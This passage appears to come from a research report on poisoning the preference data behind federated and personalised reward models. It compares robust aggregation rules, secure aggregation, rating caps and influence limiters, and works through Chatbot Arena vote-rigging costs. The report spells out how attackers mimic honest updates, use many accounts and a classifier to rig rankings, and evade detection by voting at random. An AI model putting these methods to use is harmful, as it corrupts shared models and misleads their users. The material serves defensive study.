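To see why, suppose the preferred model is a single number, and the server receives updates from 90 users who want 0 and ten who want 1. If the ten are attackers, all the honest users want 0, so the right answer is 0. But if the ten are an honest minority and ten attackers are hiding among the 90, the honest users are 80 people who want 0 and ten who want 1, and their average is 10/90.

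The server receives the same data in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. If it answers 0, it's wrong by 0.11 in the second case. If it answers 0.05 as a compromise, it's wrong in the first case, where the honest users all agree. Collecting more data from each user doesn't help, because the server already has every user's exact stated preferences.

In the second case, the attackers vote with the majority, so their behaviour doesn't look strange. A server designed to be robust then ignores the minority. A defence that removes unusual users would make this attack more effective.

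Suppose again that the number is a reward model's score difference between a formal and a casual answer. If the two honest users who disagree most are two points apart, the unavoidable error of 11% is about 0.22 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in earlier examples, an error of that size would multiply the language model's odds of choosing one answer over the other by about nine.

The limit is proportional to how much honest users disagree, so it matters little for questions on which they agree and a great deal for matters of taste or politics. It is also a best case, and a badly designed system can do much worse. For example, if the system uses a squared penalty, a single attacker can cause an error of any size.

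*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) argues that large language models face a more severe form of the same problem. Their data come from huge numbers of people who would finish the same sentence differently, for example by naming different tennis players as the greatest of all time. This variation makes a malicious contributor hard to identify.

Scarce data makes honest users look even more different from one another. If a user supplies $m$ examples and the model has $d$ parameters, random variation alone puts the user's gradient at a typical distance of

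$$\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$$

from its true value, where $\sigma$ is the variation in each parameter for a single example. For a user with 100 ratings and a shared matrix of 32,768 entries, the size in the earlier example from Eldagla and colleagues, this is about $18\sigma$. Two users with identical tastes could therefore send very different updates, which gives an attacker more room to hide.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that nobody can make large models both highly accurate and secure against such contributors. They base this on the claim that training a large model securely is unlikely to be easier than estimating an average securely. The claim is plausible because training repeatedly averages gradients, but it isn't a proof about language models.

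### Where the theorem stops

False data and false updates are equivalent only for convex losses, so the result doesn't cover most of the systems described so far. A neural network can compute the same function with many different sets of parameters, so the system has no single "preferred model" to learn. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest applying the theory to a network's last layer and keeping the earlier layers fixed. The attack worked when they tried this on an image classifier, but they supplied the false data as the lists of numbers that the last layer receives. They acknowledge that a real attacker would have to find images that produce those numbers.

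Someone attacking a reward model would have to find prompts and responses with the right embeddings, which is even harder for a user who can only rate what the assistant writes.

The theorem would apply to a reward model that scores fixed embeddings with a full weight vector for each user and uses a penalty to tie each vector to a global one. It doesn't apply to LoRe or PReF, because they multiply shared and personal parameters together, so the loss isn't jointly convex in the two. It also doesn't apply to FedBis or FedBiscuit, because their selectors use LoRA to adjust a neural network's inner layers. The theorem gives reason to suspect that these four systems are vulnerable, but doesn't prove it.

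The theorem also compares only the end results of the two kinds of attack, not their speed, and the false data may have to be very large. A compromised device can reverse an average in one round, while someone with a rating button might need thousands of ratings to do the same. The device can also change its behaviour from round to round, or wait until the last round to attack. Because the theorem covers only attacks that converge, it doesn't guarantee that false data could match these.

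Finally, a provider can choose to learn each user's preferences less faithfully. The joint loss adds up the errors on all of a user's data, so a user who supplies more data can pull their personal model further from the global one. If the system instead averages each user's errors, as LoRe does, extra ratings no longer add weight, and the faithfulness condition fails.

That protection can make models less accurate when users are honest. Farhadkhani and colleagues compared sums with averages on images of clothing, with 60% of the training labels randomised. One user had 60,000 images and ten others had ten each. With sums, the simplest model was 80% accurate for all of them. With averages, it was 58% accurate for the user with the most data and 52% for the others, because the system gave ten images as much weight as 60,000.

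## Can robust aggregation remove attackers without removing unusual but honest users?

Robust aggregation can limit how far a single client moves the shared model. It can't reliably separate an attacker from an honest user with unusual preferences, because the two can send identical updates. In several tests, robust rules produced a worse shared model than plain averaging. FLTrust, the rule with the best results, compares each update with one that the server computes from trusted data, so someone has to decide whose data to trust.

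### Five updates and seven ways to combine them

Suppose a shared reward model contains a single number, the score of a blunt answer minus the score of a tactful one. Five clients each send a change to that number. Three clients who like blunt answers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. An honest user who prefers tact sends −1.0, and so does an attacker. If the server could identify the attacker, it would average the other four updates and get 0.5.

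The average of all five values is 0.2, and their median, the middle value, is 0.9. The median limits the attacker's influence, but it limits the honest dissenter's influence just as much because both of their values are −1.0. In this case, the median is further than the average of all five from 0.5, the average of the four honest values.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, describe the main alternatives to averaging:

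- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean discards the few highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The operator chooses how many to discard, ideally at least as many from each end as there are attackers.
- The geometric median treats each client's whole update as a point, and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For a single number, this is the ordinary median.
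- Krum assumes that $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses the one update with the lowest total and discards the rest.
- Multi-Krum computes the same totals but averages several of the updates with the lowest ones, typically $n-f$ of them.
- FLTrust requires the server to train on a small, clean dataset of its own, which produces a reference update $u_0$. Each client's update $u_i$ gets a weight according to how closely its direction matches the reference.

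The FLTrust weight is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, so the combined update is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i, \qquad s_i = \max\big(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\big).$$

In the example, if Krum assumes one attacker, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its two nearest neighbours. The totals are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.05 for the three similar updates and 3.61 for each −1.0, so Krum picks 1.0, which has the lowest total.

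The table below gives each rule's result for three attackers. The four honest updates stay the same, so the right answer is always 0.5.

| Rule | Attacker sends −1.0 | Attacker sends −100 | Attacker sends +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | −19.6 | 0.6 |
| Median or geometric median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.97 |
| Krum, one assumed attacker | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
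| Multi-Krum, one assumed attacker | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| FLTrust, reference update of +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An attacker who sends −100 pulls the plain average far from the right answer but barely affects the other rules, which is why people use them. If the attacker instead sends +1.0, like the majority, the plain average comes closest to the right answer. Multi-Krum, which was exactly right in the other two cases, now discards the honest dissenter. Zhang and colleagues call copying an honest client's update a mimic attack, and note that it is hard to filter out because the copy looks legitimate. The previous section's lower bound on the error means that no rule could avoid this problem entirely.

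FLTrust's result depends entirely on the reference. If the trusted data came from someone who prefers tact, the reference would be −1.0, so FLTrust would give no weight to the three clients who like blunt answers and would move the number by −1.0.

The coordinate-wise median can also discard feedback from users who disagree with nobody. Suppose three honest clients each rate a different subject, and a separate parameter handles each subject. Their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three values for every parameter are zero, so the median is zero and the model learns nothing. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. Real models don't keep subjects this separate, but subjects rated by fewer than half the clients would probably still lose influence.

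### What the rules assume

Apart from FLTrust, all these rules need an honest majority. Krum needs slightly more, because $2f+2$ must be smaller than $n$, so it tolerates at most 48 attackers among 100 clients. Krum and Multi-Krum also need an estimate of $f$, which operators seldom know (Yang and Imam, 2025, *Secure and Private Federated Learning*). If the operator sets $f$ to one and nobody attacks, Multi-Krum still discards a client, most likely the one with the least common views.

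According to Zhang and colleagues, the designers of all the rules except FLTrust assumed that clients hold similar amounts of data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, honest updates differ only by chance, so an update far from the rest is suspicious. For a reward model, this would mean that everyone asks about similar things and has similar tastes. Users differ in both, which is why developers build personalised reward models.

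### Poisoned clicks in a shared search engine

The closest evidence on user feedback comes from search. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (Wang and Zuccon, 2023) simulated ten clients that jointly trained a model to rank search results. In each round, every client ran five queries, updated its model based on which results its user clicked, and sent the model to the server. Training lasted 10,000 rounds.

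The researchers simulated three kinds of honest user. Perfect users always clicked the most relevant results and never clicked irrelevant ones. Navigational users usually stopped after clicking a highly relevant result. Informational users clicked many results, including 40% of the irrelevant ones they saw. The attackers, who made up 10% to 40% of the clients, clicked every irrelevant result they saw and none of the most relevant.

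With plain averaging, attackers who controlled 20% of the clients could do significant damage when the honest users were navigational or informational. When the honest users were perfect, attackers had to control many more clients to do much harm.

The defences helped least with informational users, whose clicks were the noisiest. Krum generally helped once attackers made up at least 20% of clients. But with informational users it made no difference on the smallest of the four datasets at any share of attackers, or on one of the larger datasets at 40%. Multi-Krum did slightly better than Krum with navigational users and worse with informational ones. The median gave informational users no protection when 30% or 40% of clients were malicious, and the trimmed mean also did poorly at 40%.

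Noise, like scarce data, spreads out the honest updates, which makes a false one harder to distinguish from them. Chatbot ratings are probably closer to the informational clicks than to the perfect ones, since even InstructGPT's trained contractors often disagreed.

Some defences did more harm than the attack. When only one client in ten was malicious, Krum cost more in ranking quality than it saved on three of the four datasets. In one test with navigational users and the same share of attackers, the median made the rankings worse than having no defence. With no attackers at all, Krum and the median both produced worse rankings than plain averaging. (The paper's summary names the trimmed mean instead of the median.)

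Wang and Zuccon suggest that an operator who can reliably detect attacks could switch on a defence only when it is needed. That would avoid the defence's drawbacks when there is no attack, but a reliable detector would have to tell false feedback from honest feedback that looks the same, and the defences fail because they can't do this.

They also tested attackers who send made-up updates instead of training on false clicks. Updates tailored to get past a particular rule did more damage than false clicks, especially against Krum and Multi-Krum. A simpler method, adding a small amount of carefully chosen noise, did less damage than false clicks in nearly every setting. Controlling a device's software therefore helps an attacker most when they know which rule the server uses.

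All the honest users in this study agreed on which results were relevant and differed only in how carefully they clicked, so the experiment couldn't show how the rules affect people with minority tastes. *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024), a thesis that includes the study, tested honest disagreement separately. When clients differed in which documents they considered relevant, the shared model became much worse, and existing remedies didn't help. When they differed only in clicking habits, it made no significant difference. According to Wang, noisy clicks only slow the model's learning, while different tastes change its direction, which is also what an attacker tries to do.

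### When averaging beats the defences

*FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) tested the rules against false labels and reversed updates, using image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ten clients held different mixtures of the categories, and three were malicious. In the label-flipping attack, the malicious clients reversed the numbering of the categories, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. In the sign-flipping attack, they trained normally but reversed their updates and tripled their length before sending them.

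| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | With label flipping | With sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 87.34% | 78.93% | 10.00% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.94% | 71.19% | 57.17% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.07% | 71.94% | 51.44% |
| Krum | 52.95% | 52.70% | 51.82% |
| FLTrust | 87.81% | 86.20% | 85.95% |

Under sign flipping, plain averaging did no better than guessing, while every robust rule did far better. But under label flipping, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all did worse than plain averaging. Each attack result comes from only two runs, and the results for plain averaging varied by several points between them, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

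In the same study, malicious clients using label flipping contributed 29.1% of the combined update with plain averaging and 26.7% with the median, so the median hardly reduced their influence. False labels produce updates of ordinary size, and when honest clients hold different data, an extreme value may well come from an honest client with photographs nobody else has. A rule that ignores extreme values then loses useful information and keeps most of the malicious influence.

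Krum excluded the label-flippers almost completely, but because it uses only one client per round, it also excluded six of the seven honest clients. This lowered its accuracy by about 34 percentage points even when nobody attacked. Yang and Imam warn that relying on a single update can be unstable when clients' data differ, and their own variant of Krum averages many updates instead.

FLTrust did best because its reference came from 500 correctly labelled photographs, drawn from the same collection as the test images. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most favourable kind of trusted data. Such data hardly exists for preferences, because there is no correct label for whether a blunt answer is better than a tactful one.

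Zhang and colleagues ran a broader benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences on two image datasets. On handwritten digits, they averaged the model's accuracy under each aggregation rule over eight attacks that manipulate updates. When clients held similar data and took several training steps between updates, the median scored 85.9% and plain averaging 75.1%. When clients' data differed, the median fell to 59.7% and plain averaging to 56.5%. The trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median did worse than plain averaging, scoring between 44% and 49%, while FLTrust scored 90.8%.

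Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for clients with different data. On CIFAR-10, however, Multi-Krum, the median and FLTrust each averaged about 71% with such clients, compared with 56.8% for plain averaging. Only FLTrust did well on both digits and photographs, and an operator can't know in advance whether a reward model will behave more like the models trained on digits or those trained on photographs.

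### The same update from different motives

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Vision Paper* that preferences make the problem especially hard because honest users and attackers can send the same update. For example, a community that sincerely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation might prefer the same answers about vaccines. *Vision Paper* concludes that no existing method can handle this case.

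When an attacker and an unusual but honest user send the same update, no rule that looks only at updates can tell them apart, however accurately it measures distance or direction. This is the identification problem.

An earlier study, *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), found a similar problem in language models. Malicious clients trained on harmful examples that they had generated automatically, and the server could hardly distinguish their updates from honest ones. The proposed defense leaves the aggregation unchanged and repairs the finished model by fine-tuning it on safe examples. This makes sense when the provider knows how the model should behave, but it wouldn't reverse a campaign to promote one brand of phone, because the provider has no agreed set of correct opinions about phones.

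A defence can also look for updates that are suspiciously similar, rather than unusual. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when clients jointly fine-tune a language model, attackers' updates resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. But an honest community with a strong shared taste might also send similar updates, so this defence could remove its members too.

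In *FedReason*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues propose a method in which a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, inspects the clients' updates every ten rounds and writes a program to combine them. Against label flipping, the method achieved 84.94% accuracy, close to FLTrust. But in a run without any attackers, Claude wrongly identified two honest clients as label flippers. Neither client had any photographs in one of the ten categories, so ordinary training had steered their models away from predicting that category, much as false labels would have done.

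The resulting programs excluded the two clients in 36 of the last 40 rounds. The clients had been training a narrower version of the shared model. In the rounds the researchers checked, that version was 53% to 54% accurate when the server excluded them and 58% to 63% accurate when it included them. The server didn't detect the mistake because it tested only the full-sized model on its trusted photographs, and the excluded clients' contribution mainly helped clients like themselves. The same could easily happen to a group of users with unusual tastes.

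None of these studies tests the rules on a federated reward model under attack. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models directly on preferences, using 120 comparisons divided among five simulated clients, but included no attackers. They propose a benchmark to fill this gap. It would divide real preference data by language, subject or demographic group, make perhaps 10% of the clients malicious, and report results for honest clients only. It would also report accuracy for the worst-served client and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, because a defence could improve the average while removing a minority's influence entirely.

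### Choosing whom to trust

If the server can't infer a client's motives from its updates, it needs another source of information. Jiang and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted "anchor" clients. The server would use the anchors' updates to define a safe region, and filter out any update that points in a very different direction or is much too large. This resembles FLTrust, but relies on trusted clients instead of a trusted dataset.

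They also suggest checking clients' preferences on prompts where the safe answer is already known. This would catch a client who prefers instructions for making a weapon to a refusal, but not a vendor who marks down every answer that recommends a competitor, because neither of the answers the vendor compares is unsafe. The check therefore protects against the attacks that people most agree are harmful, but not against those that involve taste or commercial interests.

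A third proposal is to set a limit in advance on how far an honest client's preferences can differ from a common starting point, and to treat anyone beyond that limit as an attacker. This makes the decision explicit, but designers still need some basis for choosing the limit, and a sincere user who falls outside it is treated like a malicious one.

Jiang and colleagues say that their anchors and safe prompts would make attacks harder without solving the identification problem. One of their arguments for federated training is that central annotation gives too much influence to English-speaking, Western and high-income people. A provider that chose its anchors from the same population would bring that bias back, and its filter would most disadvantage the communities that federated training was supposed to include. Jiang and colleagues ask who should control the server and what recourse a community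 would have if the shared model harmed it, but leave both questions to future work.

Trusted data can also fail on subjects they don't cover. Suppose a model has one parameter for a common subject and another for a rare one. The trusted data cover only the common subject, so the reference update is (1, 0). Eight honest clients also send (1, 0). A ninth honest client, who rates only the rare subject, sends (0, 1). An attacker rates the common subject honestly and the rare one falsely, and sends (0.8, −0.6).

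FLTrust gives the ninth client no weight, because that update is at right angles to the reference. It gives the attacker a weight of 0.8. The rare subject's parameter therefore changes by

$$\frac{0.8 \times (-0.6)}{8 + 0 + 0.8} \approx -0.05,$$

whereas plain averaging would have changed it by +0.04. The defence removes the only honest opinion on the subject and keeps the false one.

Real updates overlap more than these do, so the effect would usually be weaker. But *RFLPA* (Mai, Yan and Pang, 2024) suggests that a trusted dataset might contain about 200 examples, far too few to cover everything people ask a chatbot. As with the false ratings discussed earlier, rare subjects would be the easiest to attack. A provider could reduce the risk by keeping separate trusted examples for each subject, but it would then need trustworthy raters for all of them.

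### Checking updates that the server cannot see

All these rules require the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from it to protect users' privacy. An individual update can reveal properties of a user's data, and sometimes the server can reconstruct the data from it.

Clients can hide their updates with secret sharing. Suppose a client wants to hide the number 3. It picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 3, such as $3 + 2x$, and sends the line's heights at $x=1$ and $x=2$, which are 5 and 7, to two different clients. Neither height alone reveals the 3, but together they determine the line. Another client hides the number 4 in the line $4 + x$, with heights of 5 and 6. Each recipient adds the heights it holds, which gives 10 at $x=1$ and 13 at $x=2$. These totals lie on the line $7 + 3x$, so the server learns that the hidden numbers add up to 7 without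 learning either of them.

That is enough for an average, but not for a median, which requires the server to put the values in order. RFLPA, the system that Mai and colleagues designed, gets around the conflict by choosing a rule that needs very little information about each update. It uses FLTrust's weights, which depend only on an update's length and its similarity to the reference, and computes both from the shares. Each round has four stages:

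1. The server sends out its reference update. Each client rescales its own update to the same length, splits it into shares, and sends them in encrypted form to the other clients.
2. The clients use the shares to compute new shares of each update's length and of its similarity to the reference.
3. The server combines the new shares, checks that no update is too long, and turns the similarities into weights.
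4. The clients apply the weights to the shares they hold, and the server reconstructs only the weighted total.

The server can access each client's weight and the combined update, but not the individual updates. Mai and colleagues tested the system on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 69% when 30% of clients flipped labels, compared with 59% for plain averaging. Without attackers, its accuracy was 74%, two percentage points below plain averaging.

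The amount of data each client must send is a practical obstacle. For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each client had to send about 82.5 megabytes per round. The LoRA adapter for Llama 2 7B that Chen and colleagues describe in *FedGraph* has about 16.8 million trainable parameters. If the data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, each phone would have to send over 800 megabytes per round. That is still much less than was needed by BREA, an earlier system that used secret sharing to compare every pair of updates. Mai and colleagues say that their design could use Krum instead of FLTrust, but that a median would be harder because comparing hidden values takes many rounds of messages.

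RFLPA hides the updates, but it still needs trusted data, and its weights reveal information about users. In image classification, a low weight may mean only that a client has unusual photographs, but in a reward model the provider could use the weights to see how closely a user's preferences match the trusted data. If that data included comparisons on a political question, the provider could learn from each round's weights roughly which users disagreed with those comparisons.

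## How far do limits on each contributor help against coordinated accounts?

Limits on each contributor work well against one person with one account, but they only make the attack more expensive for someone who controls many accounts, because each new account can contribute up to the limit. The protection therefore depends mostly on how much an account costs to create and run.

### What a cap of five ratings does

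Suppose 4,000 honest users rate five responses each, which gives a provider 20,000 ratings. An attacker with one account adds 2,000 false ratings, which is 9.1% of the data. If the provider counts at most five ratings per account, the attacker's share falls to 0.025%. But the attacker can get back to 9.1% by using 400 fake accounts with five ratings each.

In general, if honest users supply $H$ ratings and each of the attacker's $A$ accounts uses its full allowance of $c$, the attacker's share is

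$$\frac{Ac}{H + Ac}.$$

A stricter cap doesn't help here, because it reduces $H$ as well as $c$. A cap of one leaves 4,000 honest ratings and 400 false ones, so the attacker still has 9.1% of the ratings, and the provider has discarded four-fifths of its honest data. Once a cap is low enough to restrict everyone, the attacker's share of the ratings equals their share of the accounts.

A cap on an account's total also does little to protect rarely rated subjects. One account could submit all five false ratings that reversed the seven-to-three vote in the earlier example without exceeding its cap. Counting only one rating per account on each subject would force the attacker to use five accounts, but the provider would have to decide which ratings are about the same subject.

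LoRe's equal weighting of users avoids discarding ratings, but it makes fake accounts less work to run. The 400 accounts need to submit only 400 ratings, one each, instead of the 2,000 they need under the cap of five.

### Clipping and differential privacy

When devices send model updates instead of ratings, the provider can limit the size of each update. Clipping shrinks any update $u$ that is longer than a chosen length $C$:

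$$u \;\rightarrow\; u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|u\|}\right).$$

In the earlier example of federated averaging, one compromised client outweighed 99 honest ones that each sent +0.01. If the server clips at 0.01, the false update hardly changes the average. A looser limit of 0.1 would also stop a single attacker, but ten compromised clients among 100 could then outweigh the other 90. However, a tight limit also prevents an honest user who feels ten times as strongly as the others from counting more than they do.

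User-level differential privacy adds random noise to hide whether any particular person took part. A training method has this property with parameter $\varepsilon$ if adding or removing all of one user's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This bound also limits poisoning. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a model trained on honest data has a 1% chance of recommending a certain product, one account can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%.

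For $k$ accounts acting together, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Ten accounts could raise the chance to 2.7%. With 47 accounts, the limit on that chance is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, though the attack might still fail.

Noise also obscures feedback most when few people contribute. To get $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a single number with updates clipped at 0.01, the standard method adds noise with a typical size of about 0.14 to the total. If 100 honest clients each send +0.01, their total of 1.00 is still clear, but the total of 0.10 from only ten such clients is usually hard to distinguish from the noise.

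### What it costs to rig Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, shows how these limits affect how much effort a real attack takes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes, which gives each language model a score. The votes produce a ranking and don't train an assistant, but the fitted model is a shared preference model that anyone can try to influence.

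*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker on a copy of the site built from about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker votes for a chosen model whenever it appears and otherwise abstains. This requires recognizing the model's answers, which a simple classifier based on word counts could do with more than 95% accuracy on suitable prompts.

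| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker who votes only when their favourite model appears spends most of their effort waiting, because a given model appears in only about 1.5% of comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this wait. Bradley–Terry scores are relative, so a vote between two other models can help the favourite by lowering a rival. With 20,000 new votes, this strategy raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only in comparisons that included the favourite. In some cases, a few hundred votes changed a ranking.

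A larger site is harder to rig, but only in proportion to its size. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that in a set of about 100,000 public votes, an attacker could often move a model up two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes, or 2% of the total. The number required grew roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes, as the earlier vote count predicts when honest and false votes bear on the same question. LMArena's main ranking has more than five million votes, and 2% of that is about 100,000.

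Huang and colleagues express the attacker's bill as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, $m$ is the number each account may take, and the last term is the one-off cost of the classifier. With no defences, one account can do everything and each action is almost free, so the total is about the $440 it cost to build the classifier.

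Each defence raises a different part of the attacker's costs. Rate limits reduce $m$. At 100 prompts per account, moving Claude from fifth place to first would require 2,060 accounts. Login raises the price of each account by tying it to an email address, phone number or social media profile. Most honest users already have one of these, but the attacker needs thousands. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots, adds a small cost to each action.

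Rejecting repeated prompts would make an attack much more expensive if the attacker had to train a new classifier for each prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that each classifier costs about $2.20 to train, so 206,000 prompts would cost roughly $450,000. But Min and colleagues trained a single classifier that identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen. An attacker with such a classifier wouldn't have to pay for each new prompt.

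Detection helped mainly against careless attackers. When Min and colleagues suspended users who cast the same vote 100 times in a row, an attacker who always abstained lost 80% of the gain. Random voting evades that rule, but a statistical test that compares each user's votes with normal behaviour catches it. The test does not catch an attacker who follows the public ranking whenever their favoured model is absent. Huang and colleagues could catch such copying by publishing a slightly falsified ranking, but this misleads everyone who consults it.

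Splitting the votes among many accounts makes such tests weaker still, because each account leaves less evidence. Min and colleagues therefore tried judging individual votes instead of users, discarding any vote that went against a strongly expected result. Even with the strictest setting of this filter, the attacker gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten.

These are simulations. When Huang and colleagues published in January 2025, the site's developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding login. Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire enough real people to make the attack almost impossible to prevent.

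Someone poisoning a chatbot's ratings would avoid some of these costs because they don't need to identify a hidden model and can rate every suitable response. In the central example, submitting 2,000 false ratings under a cap of five per account takes 400 accounts. Those would cost $400 at $1 each, and even at $10 each, only $4,000.

### Rules that limit how far one voter can move a score

A cap limits an account's share of the data, but even a small share can change a score a lot. If only one person has rated an item, the average and the median both equal that person's rating, however extreme it is. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents rules that limit how far each account can move a score. One of the researchers, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to judge which should be recommended.

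They require that removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most a chosen amount $L$. A group of $F$ attackers can then shift a score by at most $F \times L$, even if no honest person has rated the item. Their basic rule, a regularised median, picks the score $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|,$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s rating. Each voter pulls the score towards their rating with the same force, as under the unsquared penalty described earlier. The first term pulls it back to zero, more strongly as the score moves away.

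Suppose $L$ is 0.1. A single voter who rates an item at 100 moves its score from 0 to 0.1, and ten such voters move it to 1. Honest voters face the same limit, so if five of them rate an item at 1, its score is only 0.5, and it takes ten to bring it to 1.

The full method, Mehestan, also corrects for people who use rating scales differently. It puts each person's ratings on a common scale by comparing them with other people's ratings of the same items, then applies the regularised median. If all voters agree apart from their use of the scale, and any two of them have rated at least two items in common that neither rated equally, Mehestan recovers their shared preferences once each item has more than

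$$\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest difference between two scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero difference}}\right)^2$$

votes. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and with $L$ at 0.1, that is 1,280 votes per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee needs that many.

In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, setting $L$ to 0.1 instead of having no limit made the results only slightly less accurate when everyone was honest and much more accurate under attack. But when voters had rated very few items in common, a simpler median did better because Mehestan couldn't match their scales.

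With a limit of $L = 0.1$, 400 fake accounts could shift a score by up to 40. To keep their effect to half a point at most, $L$ could be no higher than 0.00125, and at least 800 honest voters would then have to agree before a score could reach 1. Few subjects that people discuss with a chatbot would get that many ratings. Mehestan's guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because Mehestan scores a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated.

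### Weight that accounts have to earn

A system can give new accounts almost no influence and let them earn more. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed this for recommender systems, which predict what a person will like from other people's ratings. Each account starts with a small balance. When an account's rating would normally move the system's prediction from $p$ to $q$, the system moves it only a fraction $\beta$ of the way, where $\beta$ equals the account's balance, up to a maximum of one.

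Later, the person for whom the system made the prediction rates the item too. The balance then changes by

$$\beta \times \big(\text{error of } p - \text{error of } q\big),$$

so it rises if the account's rating pointed in the right direction and falls if it didn't. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, draw on prediction markets, which reward or punish people for the changes they make to a shared forecast.

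If errors lie between zero and one, an account can't lose more than its balance. With a measure such as squared error, an account never harms the predictions by more than its balance falls. Over time, $n$ fake accounts can therefore do no more net harm than their combined starting balances. Starting every account with a balance of 1/400 would limit 400 accounts to as much net harm as one completely wrong prediction.

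Honest newcomers also start at 1/400. If each of their ratings would have reduced the error by 0.1, their balance grows by 10% per rating and they need about 63 ratings to reach full influence. Protection against 4,000 fake accounts would raise that to about 87. This loss of honest input grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts, but no design can avoid it. According to a research summary from IGERT, a US graduate training programme, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender able to resist $n$ fake raters must in the worst case discard about $\log n$ information from each genuine rater.

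This is a much better trade-off than a fixed cap, but the guarantee covers only net harm, so an account could build up a large balance by rating cooking answers honestly, then use it to promote one brand of phone. The method also relies on later ratings from real people. If fake accounts supply those too, they could presumably vouch for one another. A system that kept one balance per account for all purposes would also give little influence to users with unusual tastes, because their ratings do little to improve predictions for the majority.

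### When ordinary users have a reason to exaggerate

Some people who use the product normally give false ratings because they want the shared model to suit them better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single labeller can gain by rating falsely. Suppose one labeller values only detail and another values only warmth. Answer A has 0.5 points of each quality, while answer B has 0.75 points of detail and no warmth. A is worth 1 point to the two labellers together and B is worth 0.75, so a method that maximises their total picks A.

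Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then appears to be worth nothing to them, while B still appears to be worth 0.75. The apparent totals are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method picks B. The lie raises the first labeller's real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the other's from 0.5 to zero. A cap on ratings wouldn't prevent this, because the first labeller doesn't need to submit more ratings than anyone else.

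A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the possible benefit in the worst case. Their proof uses a classic theorem about elections, which implies that a strategyproof method with no further restrictions must follow one person's wishes, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite answer but share a second choice that they like almost as much. Following one person's wishes would give only that person their favourite, even though the shared second choice would nearly satisfy all 100.

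To do better, they also assume that the language model can adjust each quality of its answers independently, for example by becoming warmer without losing detail. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median weight for each quality, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data. A labeller whose weight for warmth is already below the median gains nothing by pretending to value it even less, because the median doesn't change.

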